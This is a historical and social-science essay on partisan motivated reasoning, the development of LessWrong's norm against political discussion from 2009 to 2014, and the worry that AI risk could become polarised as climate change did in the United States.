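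Political bias also affects accuracy less than the ordinary difficulty of the problem does. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the skin-cream and gun-law problems to 1,000 Americans. About half the answers were wrong, roughly what guessing would produce, and participants did no worse overall on the gun law than on the skin cream. When the researchers showed the same data as shaded lines instead of a table, accuracy rose from 43 to 56 percent. That 13-point gain is larger than the 9-point effect of political loyalty in the 2023 study, though the two samples differ. In these experiments, politics shifts some of people's answers, a weaker effect than Yudkowsky's title suggests.

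### Bias, or different prior beliefs

A difference between liberals and conservatives does not prove that either side is biased. People with different experiences and information start from different beliefs, and a reasonable person takes those beliefs into account when judging new evidence.

Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure that gun bans reduce crime, and Bob is 90 percent sure that they increase it. Both think that half of all studies are sound and half are worthless. They expect a sound study to reach the right conclusion nine times out of ten, and a worthless one to reach it half the time. A new study then finds that bans increase crime. By the rules of probability, Ann should now be about 26 percent sure that the study is sound, and Bob about 62 percent sure. Both judge the study honestly, even though each trusts a study more when it agrees with what they already believe. The students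 in the death penalty experiment may have been doing something similar.

Ann should still become a little less confident about bans. The students said that mixed evidence had made them more extreme, which is harder to defend, but this was only their own impression of how they had changed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three survey experiments to test whether unwelcome evidence pushes people further away from the view it supports, and found no sign that it does.

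The question about the skin cream and the gun law is less open to this objection, because it asks what a particular table shows, and that has a right answer even if the study is worthless. But prior beliefs could still affect who checks their work, even without motivated reasoning. People who add up a restaurant bill and get roughly what they expected rarely add it up again.

Yu and Opfer found some support for this. In their planned analysis, numerate people were not more biased towards their party's view. But in an unplanned analysis of what each person already believed about gun bans, more numerate people's accuracy depended more on whether the data agreed with their beliefs. The same thing happened with the skin cream, which has nothing to do with politics. This result is tentative and needs testing by others, because the analysis was unplanned and the participants came from an online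 work site. Stagnaro and colleagues did not find the pattern in their larger and more representative sample, and political identity still made a difference of about 8 points after they accounted for prior beliefs.

*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments on whether people judge the same information more favourably when it helps their own side. The average correlation between helping someone's side and being judged favourably was 0.245. If half of all readers approve of a study, a correlation of that size would mean that about 62 percent approve when it suits their side and 38 percent when it doesn't. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255.

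Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that such results might reflect prior beliefs. Ditto et al. (2019) replied that they had chosen the studies least open to that explanation. *Of preferences and priors* describes a more direct test, in which some partisans judged a study's quality before they knew its results. The researchers used these ratings as an impartial standard. Partisans who knew the results departed from that standard, and their prior beliefs and preferences each contributed independently to the departure.

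Researchers are still working on the problem. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that rational and motivated learning often look alike, and they designed an experiment around the order in which people receive information. Order shouldn't matter to someone who simply adds up the evidence, so if people reach different beliefs when they learn which party supports a proposal before reading about it rather than after, the party label has probably changed how they read. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) studied why partisans believe false claims that favour their side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they concluded that differences in knowledge are only part of the explanation.

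The evidence suggests that political loyalty moderately distorts judgment, and that researchers in early experiments attributed to it some disagreements that honest people with different prior beliefs would also have had.

### Whether politics is a bad subject for learning

Much less research bears on Yudkowsky's claim about teaching, since most of these experiments measured reasoning rather than learning. One hint comes from Yu and Opfer's shaded lines, which helped people about as much with the gun law as with the skin cream. People who saw the lines first then did somewhat better on the table. If political feeling blocked learning, the lines should have helped less with guns. But the table showed the same data again, so some people may have repeated their first answer.

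Feedback about accuracy may matter more than whether the subject is political. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) describes people who at first gave too much weight to sources from their own side. When they could see which sources had been right, they learned to trust the reliable ones regardless of party, although they learned less well when the sources' reliability was more uncertain. Forecasting tournaments provide similar evidence. In one that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, volunteers predicted events in world politics and later learned whether they had been right. A short course in reasoning about probability made their forecasts more accurate.

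Arguments on a blog rarely provide this kind of feedback. Someone who argues about the minimum wage in a comment section doesn't find out the next month that they were wrong, so a beginner can make the same mistake for years. Yudkowsky's advice to practise on other subjects was sensible for that setting. But the people who argued about AI risk got no feedback either, so by this standard their main topic was also a poor place to learn.

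### The evolutionary explanation

Experiments on modern Americans can show that people favour their own side, but not that the habit evolved because political losers died. Testing that explanation requires evidence about how people lived in the distant past and about whether the habit appears even when nothing is at stake.

The evidence for the second point is fairly good. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys in Bristol into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred, and asked them to share out money among the other boys. They favoured members of their own group, though they did not know who those members were and had nothing to gain from them. Many accepted less money for their own group in order to beat the other group by more. People take sides very easily, which is what we would expect if the tendency were an evolved instinct, but the boys might also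 have learned it from years of playing team games.

Researchers disagree about how deadly ancient conflict was. In 2009 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated from archaeological remains and studies of recent hunter-gatherers that warfare caused about 14 percent of deaths in such societies. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile foraging societies and found that most had little to do with war. Lone individuals committed more than half of them, and common causes included personal quarrels, family feuds and groups executing their own members. The executions fit Yudkowsky's story best, because a person whose neighbours all turned against him could die for being on the wrong side. But even if politics was dangerous, that doesn't show that the danger shaped how people now judge a study of the minimum wage.

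Kahan and colleagues' explanation does not depend on an ancient environment, since people can lose friends today by disagreeing with them. Both explanations predict that people will defend their side, so the experiments on partisan reasoning can't distinguish between them. Yudkowsky's practical advice applies equally well under either explanation, because a student who stops to defend Nixon has stopped thinking about logic, whether the reaction is inherited or learned.

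## How the advice became a rule on LessWrong, 2009 to 2014

Yudkowsky's 2007 advice was about examples, but by late 2011 a LessWrong member could tell a newcomer that the site had a strong taboo against political discussion. Readers had built up this rule through comments, votes and an easily repeated slogan, without anyone announcing it. Some members objected to it from the first months.

### The founding notice and the ban on AI

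LessWrong began with a written ban on AI as a topic, but not on politics. In the founding notice, dated 23 February 2009, Yudkowsky asked members not to mention the Singularity (the idea that smarter-than-human minds will transform the world) or artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) until the end of April. He had written so much about AI on Overcoming Bias that winter that he wanted to give the new site time to establish its own subject, human rationality.

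Members took the ban seriously. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, they called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and sometimes gave the Singularity Institute a similar nickname. When a reader listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI, another thanked him and said the discussion had to wait until May. The current copy of the notice links to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, but someone may have added the link later.

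### Yudkowsky's 2009 posts on cooperation

During the same weeks, Yudkowsky wrote several posts urging rationalists to organise. In "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", from 20 March 2009, he compared two fundraising appeals. At his childhood synagogue, members called out their pledges from their seats. When he raised money online for a nonprofit he could not name under his own ban, people who refused to give explained why in public, while many donors wrote to him privately, so readers saw only the objections. He concluded that a group that cannot tolerate agreement is as irrational as one that cannot tolerate disagreement.

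Six days later, in "Your Price for Joining", he criticised people who withhold their help until a cause fixes some flaw. He thought they should help anyway if the flaw did not involve bad faith and they did not care enough to fix it themselves. By this rule, a programmer who likes a charity's work but dislikes its website should either rebuild the website or put up with it.

"Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", from 29 March, is harder to reconcile with a ban on politics. Yudkowsky argued that some causes gain support when people reason better, so their supporters should work together to spread rationality. His examples included atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, which American legislatures and voters were then fighting over. He wrote mostly about donations, volunteering and tolerance between causes, and did not ask anyone to lobby for laws on AI. But a reader who followed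 his advice would have joined more organisations, including some political ones.

Paul Crowley, a British member, published a post called "The mind-killer" on 2 May 2009, just after the AI ban ended. He argued that reducing the danger of human extinction was the best thing members could do for humanity, and that many ways of doing it would lead them into politics. He thought they avoided the subject partly because they were tired of stale political arguments online. If they could not learn to do better, he wrote, their discussions of rationality would achieve very little.

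### How readers enforced the norm

LessWrong readers could vote any post or comment up or down anonymously, without giving a reason. The site added up the votes into a score and hid comments that scored too low. From 2012 it also deducted five points from members who replied to a comment with a score of −3 or lower, which discouraged them from prolonging quarrels.

This system let a minority make the norm look unanimous. Suppose twelve people read a post about a tax bill. Nine don't mind the subject but find the post unremarkable, so they don't vote. The other three vote it down because it is political. The writer sees a score of −3 and concludes that LessWrong does not want posts about politics. Yudkowsky had described much the same problem with his fundraising appeal, when only the critics spoke up.

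The slogan also lost its original context. The LessWrong Wiki page *Less Wrong/Article summaries* summarised the 2007 essay as a warning to "beware" in discussions, because people find it hard to be rational about current political issues. This fairly describes Yudkowsky's psychological claim but omits the difference between using politics as an example and discussing it as a subject.

In an October 2011 discussion titled *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*, one member called the norm inconsistent. Courts also seek the truth by setting two sides against each other, and each side has a reason to filter the evidence. By the same logic, the member argued, LessWrong should adopt the slogan "Law is the mind-killer!" and stop discussing the murder case against Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito, which its readers had debated at length.

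Readers upvoted some political posts. Scott Alexander's "The noncentral fallacy", from August 2012, criticises slogans such as "taxation is theft" and "abortion is murder", and it now has 441 points. "Gun Control: How would we know?" appeared on 20 December 2012, six days after the Sandy Hook school shooting, and has 17. These scores come from a 2026 copy of the site and include any votes cast years later, but they suggest that a careful post could succeed even on a bitterly disputed subject.

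### The Occupy thread, November 2011

Occupy Wall Street began in September 2011, when people protesting against economic inequality and the power of banks camped in a New York park, and it soon spread to other cities. On 25 November a fairly new member called DBreneman posted *Should LessWrong be Interested in the Occupy Movements?* (2011). He described the camps as experiments in running a community, with open assemblies that voted on policy and volunteer committees for sanitation, fire safety and security. He joked that he might sound like a James Bond villain, then suggested that rationalists could help the movement, teach its members to think more rationally and so help change society.

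Several readers objected. One summarised the post as an attempt "to co-opt an explicitly non-political community" for the author's favourite movement. Another found Occupy no more interesting than the Tea Party, its conservative counterpart. A third wrote that DBreneman might not know about the "strong taboo against overtly political discussion here", and recommended reading books on politics instead, including works by Machiavelli and the community organiser Saul Alinsky.

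DBreneman replied that he had read about politics being the mind-killer and had thought his approach was "apolitical enough" (*All of DBreneman's Comments + Replies*). He apologised for suggesting that members might get involved. His post has a score of −11 in a recent copy of the site, and two of his replies have negative scores.

Other readers were more welcoming. One suggested that a small group of volunteers might try his idea, and another offered to help set up a separate forum so LessWrong could remain a peaceful place to learn. The thread also produced some useful argument. When DBreneman blamed the financial crisis on ratings agencies that approved obviously bad mortgages, a former auditor at a subprime lender explained that the agencies had actually rated bundles of loans, and that a bundle could be profitable even if a fifth of its borrowers defaulted, as long as house prices kept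 rising.

The low score is therefore weak evidence of a ban on political subjects. DBreneman had discussed a movement and also tried to recruit for it, and readers may have disliked the recruiting, the joke about taking over the world or the quality of the argument. Still, the taboo was familiar enough that a member cited it to a newcomer as an established fact, and the newcomer apologised.

### The blackout thread, January 2012

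The case of the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) is more informative than the previous one, because nearly everyone agreed about the political question. SOPA was a US House bill that would have let courts order American companies to block or stop dealing with foreign websites accused of piracy. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and many other sites went dark or displayed protests against SOPA and a similar Senate bill. LessWrong did neither, and its members debated whether it should have.

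Opponents of a blackout gave several practical reasons:

- The bill threatened the survival of sites such as Wikipedia much more directly than it threatened LessWrong.
- Wikipedia and Reddit had consulted their users first, and LessWrong had not.
- LessWrong's readers already knew about the bill, so a blackout would inform almost nobody.
- A protest would start an ugly argument about who controlled LessWrong, and would make the site look less impartial.

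A Wikipedia volunteer supported the first point and estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the editors who voted had favoured their blackout.

Someone then asked what members would do if Congress were considering an "Exterminate Less Wrong Act of 2012". A defender of neutrality replied that activism would be completely appropriate in that case, because his objection depended on costs and benefits. Another member did not care about looking impartial, but feared that ordinary political talk would damage the unusual conversations the site made possible. Neither thought political action was wrong in itself.

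Members also felt free to act on their own. One told American readers to phone, email and write to their representatives before reading any further, and another recommended faxing because Congress was slow to deliver letters. This fits Yudkowsky's 2007 remark that people should apply their rationality to politics as individuals.

In a separate discussion of SOPA, one member argued that the bill was safe to talk about because it divided both the left and the right. Another answered that people can lose their judgment over any group they identify with, whether or not it is a party. Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys support that reply. But the same reasoning would count against discussing AI safety, a cause many LessWrong members identified with, and nobody proposed to ban that topic permanently.

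On 20 January congressional leaders postponed both bills. LessWrong's absence had made no visible difference. The campaign had taken months, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a political movement to take decades. But stopping a bill is easier than passing one, and these protesters already owned some of the most popular websites in the world.

### The slogan turned on itself

On 26 January 2012, thomblake argued in *“Politics is the mind-killer” is the mind-killer* that the site had drifted from what Yudkowsky meant. He included himself among those who had taken Yudkowsky's essay too far. He wrote that a member whose real subject was politics should not lose points merely for raising it if it had something to teach about rationality. He proposed a special thread for political arguments and wanted politics to stay off-topic in most other threads. The post now has 58 points.

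One critic in the comments said the norm had become so broad that a vocal group of readers now objected to discussions of feminism, the purpose of juries, and democracy versus authoritarian rule, as well as to news about that year's Republican candidates. Another member thought political debate would get worse if calm people kept avoiding politics.

The norm could also create evidence in its own favour. One reader pointed out that if experienced members avoid politics, the people who post about it will tend to be less sensible. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 members are careless thinkers, and everyone is equally likely to write about politics. About 5 percent of political posts will be careless. If nine out of ten careful members then stop writing about politics and the careless ones continue, 95 careful and 50 careless members will be left posting about it, and about 34 percent of political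 posts will be careless. Members will think politics has damaged people's minds, even though nobody's thinking has changed.

Defenders of the norm had good answers to some of these objections. One predicted that members would label each other Blue or Green in political threads and carry those labels into every other discussion. Another was glad not to know most members' politics. A third feared that Green visitors who saw a few Blue arguments would leave, and that after several years the remaining members would stop challenging bad Blue ideas. A participant in the Melbourne meetups reported that political discussion there had done more harm than good.

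One defender of the norm replied that members could discuss politics if they really needed to, and gave the example of a bill in Congress to regulate Friendly AI research. No such bill existed, so nobody could test the exception, but the reply suggests that at least some supporters of the norm would have allowed discussion of the kind of law that people who worried about AI might want.

### From avoiding discussion to avoiding alliances

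A commenter in the same thread gave an argument, missing from Yudkowsky's essay, for why bad political arguments are a reason to avoid political action. The commenter wrote that people who want to change society should avoid antagonising their allies, so they will sometimes defend an ally's false claim. They may know at first that the claim is false but gradually come to believe it.

Suppose an AI safety group joins a union in a campaign against a dangerous AI product. The union claims that the product will eliminate half of all office jobs within a year. The group's researchers think this is wrong, but they keep quiet because saying so would embarrass the union. Two years later, they repeat the figure themselves.

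A political coalition does give a group a reason to keep quiet when its partners are wrong, but so does any alliance. A charity that depends on one rich donor, as the Singularity Institute did on Thiel, has the same reason to keep quiet when the donor is wrong. Someone who rejects political coalitions on these grounds should be just as wary of large donations. A group can reduce the danger by agreeing with its partners on one narrow demand and leaving each free to disagree about everything else.

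### "Mind-killed" as a reproach

In the 2012 debate, members also used the phrase to judge one another. One reader denied downvoting comments for being political and said the comments in question were wrong in ways "indicative of a killed mind". Another complained that people could use this label and downvotes to silence an argument without answering it.

The complaint had some merit. Calling someone mind-killed gives them nothing to check, unlike telling them that their tax estimate counts the same income twice, and a passionate denial will look like more evidence for the charge. But the person complaining wrote several very long comments that compared opponents to conformists under the Nazis, and another reader pointed out that insulting an audience rarely persuades it.

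### The trial threads and a case of spillover

LessWrong tried thomblake's suggestion about a year later. In January 2013, after a test and a poll, a member named OrphanWilde opened a thread for political discussion. Each top-level comment had to introduce an argument. Readers were supposed to vote on whether each argument was a convincing response to the previous one, even if that meant voting up both sides. They were also supposed to discuss issues instead of parties. OrphanWilde had tried to limit voting during the test but dropped the limit because it did not work. Another thread followed in February, but political threads did not become a lasting feature of the site.

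The best evidence for the defenders' fear of spillover came in July 2014, when the moderator Kaj Sotala banned a member for systematically downvoting other people's comments, regardless of their subject. Some of the targets believed that the member had chosen them for their political views. If so, this was what the defenders had predicted in 2012, but it also meant that the no-politics norm, which was in force at the time, had not kept members from learning one another's politics.

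### Two attempts to repair the slogan

In "Only You Can Prevent Your Mind From Getting Killed By Politics" (October 2013), Chris Hallquist agreed that writers should avoid gratuitous political digs. But he thought readers also had a duty not to use the word "politics" as an excuse to attack an uncomfortable fact when a writer had a good reason to mention a political subject. For example, a doctor who writes that a vaccine works has done nothing wrong, even if one party's supporters dislike hearing it.

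Hallquist shifts the responsibility to readers, whose judgment is at risk. This is fairer to writers, but it requires readers to notice their own bias when they are angry and least likely to notice it. Research on motivated reasoning gives little reason to expect that effort alone will be enough.

In "Politics is hard mode", published in July 2014, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suggested replacing "mind-killer" with "hard mode", a video game term for a setting that makes the game more difficult. He thought "mind-killer" sounded like an insult to anyone who cared about politics and encouraged people to treat the whole subject as hopeless. "Hard mode" implies that politics takes more skill, which people can acquire.

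The new phrase might attract the overconfident people whom Yudkowsky's slogan was meant to restrain, because players often choose hard mode to prove how good they are. It also implies that practice brings improvement, which is doubtful on a blog where nobody learns who was right. The posts by Hallquist and Bensinger now have 69 and 72 points, so criticism of the slogan was popular on LessWrong.

### Whether plans for AI are already political

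Some members thought the norm made no sense for a community that hoped to remake the world. One commented in the early 2010s that it was strange for people to discuss ethics and taking over the world with AI while expecting never to reach a political controversy. A Friendly AI would reduce the power of every current politician. Its designers would also have to decide how to combine the values of billions of people who disagree, which requires something like a voting system.

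Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Suppose two-thirds of people would still want strict religious laws and a third would not. The designers would then have to decide whether the majority wins, whether each group gets its own territory, or whether some freedoms are beyond any vote. Constitutions deal with the same questions, and a programmer who chooses an answer is making a political choice for everyone.

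One commenter accepted that the subject was political in this broad sense, but argued that members could still discuss it sanely because the established parties had not yet taken sides. The commenter also expected AI to develop faster than legislatures could respond, and compared future laws on it to the record industry's attempts to stop the music-sharing service Napster.

The first half of this answer is strong. It fits Kahan and colleagues' explanation of political bias, because AI safety had not become a symbol of group loyalty. But the advantage would last only as long as the parties ignored AI. The second half depends on a fast takeoff. Its comparison with Napster is poor, since a court order led to that service's closure in 2001, although file sharing continued elsewhere.

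In another exchange from the same period, a member warned that the world would not obey the Singularity Institute just because it had built a Friendly AI. Others replied that such an AI would leave its makers with no political problems to solve. One person pointed out that this dealt only with politics after the AI existed, and that governments could help or obstruct the institute before then.

### What members said about their own politics

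Scott Alexander ran regular surveys of LessWrong readers under the name Yvain and asked them to choose one of five political labels. He explained each with an example, such as Scandinavian countries for "socialist" and the US Democratic Party for "liberal". The surveys of 2011, 2013 and 2014 gave these results:

| | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Liberal | 34.5% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
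| Libertarian | 32.3% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Socialist ("social democratic" in 2014) | 26.6% | 30.7% | 38.9% |
| Conservative | 2.8% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Communist | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Libertarians were far more common on LessWrong than among the general public, but they were never a majority. Liberals and socialists together made up 61 percent of respondents in 2011 and about 66 percent in both later surveys. The apparent move from liberal to social democratic in 2014 probably reflects the new label, because the combined share barely changed.

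Conservatives were so rare among the 2013 respondents that a random group of twenty had about a 45 percent chance of including none. The norm against party politics did not produce a politically balanced membership, although the site might have been even less balanced without it.

The surveys cannot show why members avoided politics. A libertarian might have avoided it out of distrust for government regulation of AI, but a social democrat could have avoided it just as carefully because political arguments are unpleasant. The respondents were volunteers, and many lived outside the United States, where "liberal" can mean something different. Most were not AI risk specialists. In 2013, only about one in seven chose unfriendly AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that would kill most of humanity this century, and more chose an engineered pandemic.

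### The rules since 2017

LessWrong's moderators wrote part of the informal norm into policy after they relaunched the site in 2017. Members may write about politics on their personal blogs within LessWrong, but moderators generally keep such posts off the front page, where new readers would be most likely to see them. In January 2020, the moderators issued a separate notice about discussion of that year's American election.

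The title of a January 2021 post, "Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples", is close to Yudkowsky's 2007 advice. Members now discuss politics more openly when it affects subjects they care about. Among the later posts that link to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, "Russia has Invaded Ukraine" (2022) has 174 points and "What Washington Says About AGI" (January 2026) has 135.

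## The fear that AI risk would divide people as climate change did

The no-politics norm kept party politics out of discussions on LessWrong. A separate worry was that AI risk would itself become a partisan issue. People with this worry usually point to climate change. Leading American politicians of both parties took it seriously around 1990, but it now divides their voters as sharply as almost any subject.

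The comparison with climate change was rare before 2015, and the known examples from those years are forum posts and comments, not documents from the institutes. It became common only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. It is therefore poor evidence about why the Singularity Institute stayed out of politics in the 2000s.

### Early statements, 2012 to 2020

The earliest known explicit comparison is in *Open question on the certain hot global issue of importance*, a LessWrong post that seems to date from early 2012. A member, Dmytry, asked why readers downvoted comments about global warming. He predicted that the danger from unfriendly AI would become "way more controversial" once companies with a commercial interest in AI took notice, because the science of global warming was fairly solid and the case about AI was less so. He argued that if members could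 not discuss the climate now, they would not be able to discuss AI once Google decided such talk was bad for its image.

Dmytry wanted more discussion of divisive subjects, as practice for when AI became one. A reader answered that LessWrong had a tacit moratorium on partisan subjects, because taking sides would attract partisans. Dmytry asked whether AI could remain an exception if it became just as controversial. The reader expected AI to remain one, because too many members cared about the subject to stop discussing it.

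In April 2012 another member noticed that some of the rudest recent exchanges on LessWrong were about whether AI was a serious danger, including the thread on Luke Muehlhauser's published dialogue with the AI researcher Pei Wang. The member feared that AI risk was becoming a "tribalized belief category". The tribes were LessWrong regulars and the more sceptical AI researchers, not Democrats and Republicans. Someone replied that this was good news, because AI risk was bound to become political if people took it seriously. The first member answered that such high stakes made it more important to reason well.

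The closest thing to the modern argument appeared in late 2013, when a member called ColonelMustard, in *MIRI strategy*, urged MIRI to write a short, non-technical document and persuade large numbers of people that AI was dangerous. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which "accomplished nothing", and that the ideas were too unfamiliar for this format. He objected to the cost and the poor results, but did not mention political parties.

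Other members did worry about politics. One said that in Barack Obama's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency had limited mercury pollution effectively because few people fought over mercury, but had failed to limit carbon dioxide because everyone did. Another feared that the public would overreact to AI and then dismiss the whole subject, and thought this would be worse than obscurity. A supporter of publicity asked whether the world would be better off if fewer people had heard of climate change, and doubted that companies would have invested in clean energy without the publicity.

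The mercury example is weaker than it looks. The mercury rule also caused party conflict, with most Republican senators voting to overturn it in June 2012, and the same agency had also acted on climate change, setting the first federal greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010. But the comparison conveys the main idea, that officials may achieve more on a subject the public ignores.

Other comparisons with climate change on LessWrong had little to do with political parties. In a 2013 discussion of whether the world's elites would handle advanced AI well, one hopeful argument was that selfish leaders would want to prevent an AI disaster because it would kill them too. A critic answered that the incentives were as bad as for climate change, since a country that holds back bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone.

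For years, only a minority took an interest in the fear of a party split. In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined whether companies might spread doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, as tobacco and oil companies had spread doubt about the harms of their products. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, the institute's summary of his paper, reports that people sometimes used such doubt politically, but far less than they used doubt about climate change. Around February 2020, two people discussing AI polarization online thought there might be only one earlier post on the subject, written by one of them.

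### How climate change became partisan in the United States

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised that August to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". He signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it within months. In a national poll that year, 93 percent of Democrats and 86 percent of Republicans agreed that the country needed stricter environmental laws. In 2012, 93 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans agreed.

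Votes in Congress show the same change:

| Date | Proposal | Result | Party division |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | Senate bill for a federal climate research programme | 100–0 | None |
| July 1997 | Senate resolution against a treaty that exempted developing countries | 95–0 | None |
| October 2003 | Senate bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions | 43–55 | Six Republicans in favour |
| June 2009 | House bill to limit emissions through tradable permits | 219–212 | Eight Republicans in favour |
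| August 2022 | Senate bill with large subsidies for clean energy | 51–50 | No Republicans in favour |
| July 2025 | Senate bill that cut back those subsidies | 51–50 | No Democrats in favour |

The 1997 resolution concerned the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty then under negotiation that would require rich countries, but not poor ones, to reduce their emissions. Senators of both parties opposed those terms, but the public still became more divided by party. That autumn, Bill Clinton's White House campaigned for action on climate change, and business groups and prominent conservatives campaigned against it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after these campaigns. Average opinion barely changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on whether the world was warming grew from about 5 percentage points to about 18.

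The partisan gap continued to widen. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) analysed Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 that asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. Over that period, the share who said yes rose from about 60 to 70 percent among Democrats and fell from about 49 to 29 percent among Republicans. More education was associated with greater concern among Democrats but not among Republicans.

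Much of that change came after 2008, when both presidential candidates, Obama and the Republican John McCain, had promised to limit emissions. The House passed its bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on a version of it. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost the Republican primary heavily, and other Republicans could see that supporting climate laws might end their careers.

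By 2022, 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans considered climate change a major threat, according to Pew Research Center. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time, and Donald Trump's administration announced that it would also leave the convention Bush had signed in 1992.

### Why the parties divided

Few voters can check a climate model, so many rely on elite cues, which are signals from their party's politicians or media about what their side thinks. Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) combined 74 surveys to track American concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010. Statements and votes by party leaders, along with the state of the economy, explained the changes far better than extreme weather or new scientific findings. Deborah Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls across two decades and also concluded that voters had divided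 by learning where party leaders stood. These findings don't explain why the leaders chose different sides.

Industry money is part of the reason climate change divided people. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) compared what the oil company ExxonMobil and its predecessors wrote for different readers. About 80 percent of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that humans were warming the planet, and about 80 percent of the newspaper advertisements expressed doubt.

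The timing fits less well, because the coalition began eight years before Krosnick's surveys, when the gap between strong partisans was still small. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula also found that climate news quoted politicians much more often than industry groups or sceptical scientists, so the money probably influenced voters mainly through politicians.

Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that climate change also divided people because the best-known people warning about it were Democrats. Al Gore helped to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol as Clinton's vice-president, ran for president as a Democrat in 2000, and presented the most famous documentary on the subject in 2006. In a 2021 paper, Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic politicians spoke about the climate in the news earlier and more often than Republicans did, and that Republican voters became more sceptical afterwards. Hearing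 the other party's politicians take a position can apparently push voters away from it, even when their own leaders have said little.

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) gave Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with different remedies. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the statement when the remedy was government regulation, and 55 percent did when it was a free-market policy. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The Bulwark's *What Changed My Mind About Climate Change?* describes a similar pattern in both camps, with each expecting the climate outcome that suits its other political positions. Its author had once repeated the conservative claim that giving up fossil fuels would wreck the economy.

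These causes probably worked together. Suppose a carbon tax would bankrupt a coal company. The company gives money to politicians who already dislike taxes, and they denounce the tax. Their supporters conclude that people on their side don't believe in global warming. Nearly all of the tax's remaining defenders then belong to the other party, which reinforces that impression.

Each cause calls for a different precaution by people who worry about AI. If elite cues matter most, they should look for respected politicians in both parties before either party takes a position. If the messenger matters most, a general or a pastor may help more than another well-known Democrat. If the remedy matters most, they could begin with laws that conservatives like, such as ones that make companies pay for the damage they cause. None of these precautions would stop a rich industry from protecting its profits.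 Baum's 2018 paper described this risk as serious because some of the world's largest companies were developing AI, though it noted that most projects then aiming at human-level AI did not dismiss safety concerns.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Climate change was already familiar to the public when researchers began to study how it divided people. Dan Kahan and colleagues, who later ran the skin-cream experiment, wanted to know whether people would split over a technology they had barely heard of. In a study published in 2009, they surveyed more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Most respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

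The researchers first measured each person's values. People at one extreme respect authority and want government to leave individuals alone, while people at the other favour equality and collective responsibility. Half the participants then judged, without reading anything about nanotechnology, whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The other half answered the same question after reading two short paragraphs of equal length, one on possible benefits and one on possible dangers.

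Individualists and egalitarians who had not read the balanced paragraphs gave nearly the same answers. The researchers' model estimated that 61 percent of each group expected more benefit than risk. Among those who had read the paragraphs, the estimates were 86 percent for the individualists and 23 percent for the egalitarians. Nobody had told the participants what their party thought, and no company had spread doubt.

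Calm, balanced information may not prevent a split over AI. People who distrust regulation of business and people who distrust business itself can read the same page about AI and remember different parts of it.

But the experiment measured values, not party membership, and it recorded people's opinions minutes after they had read two paragraphs. It showed that people can split over an unfamiliar technology, but the parties have not divided over nanotechnology, which is now in sunscreens, clothing and computer chips. This may be because no politician had much to gain from the subject.

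Other work by Kahan helps explain what turns a possible split into a real one. In a 2010 experiment on the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, he and his colleagues attributed arguments to invented experts whose values were easy to guess. Readers divided most when each expert took the expected side, and least when the experts swapped sides, so that the traditional-looking one defended the vaccine.

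The HPV vaccine's manufacturer lobbied state legislatures in 2006 and 2007 to require it for schoolgirls, and a bitter political fight followed. The hepatitis B vaccine also protects against a sexually transmitted disease, yet states had added it to their school requirements in the 1990s with much less conflict. Kahan attributed the difference to parents hearing about the HPV vaccine from politicians, whereas they had heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their doctors.

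### The argument from climate change to AI

The comparison spread quickly in 2023. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post from that year, used Guber's article to warn that half the American public had become more sceptical about climate change as the evidence grew stronger. It urged people in AI safety not to let the same thing happen with AI. It argued that there was still time to win people over with patience and respect, because most did not yet have strong beliefs about AI and what beliefs they had did not follow existing political lines. In a later discussion, another LessWrong member complained of seeing the climate comparison "a lot" and called it a poor one.

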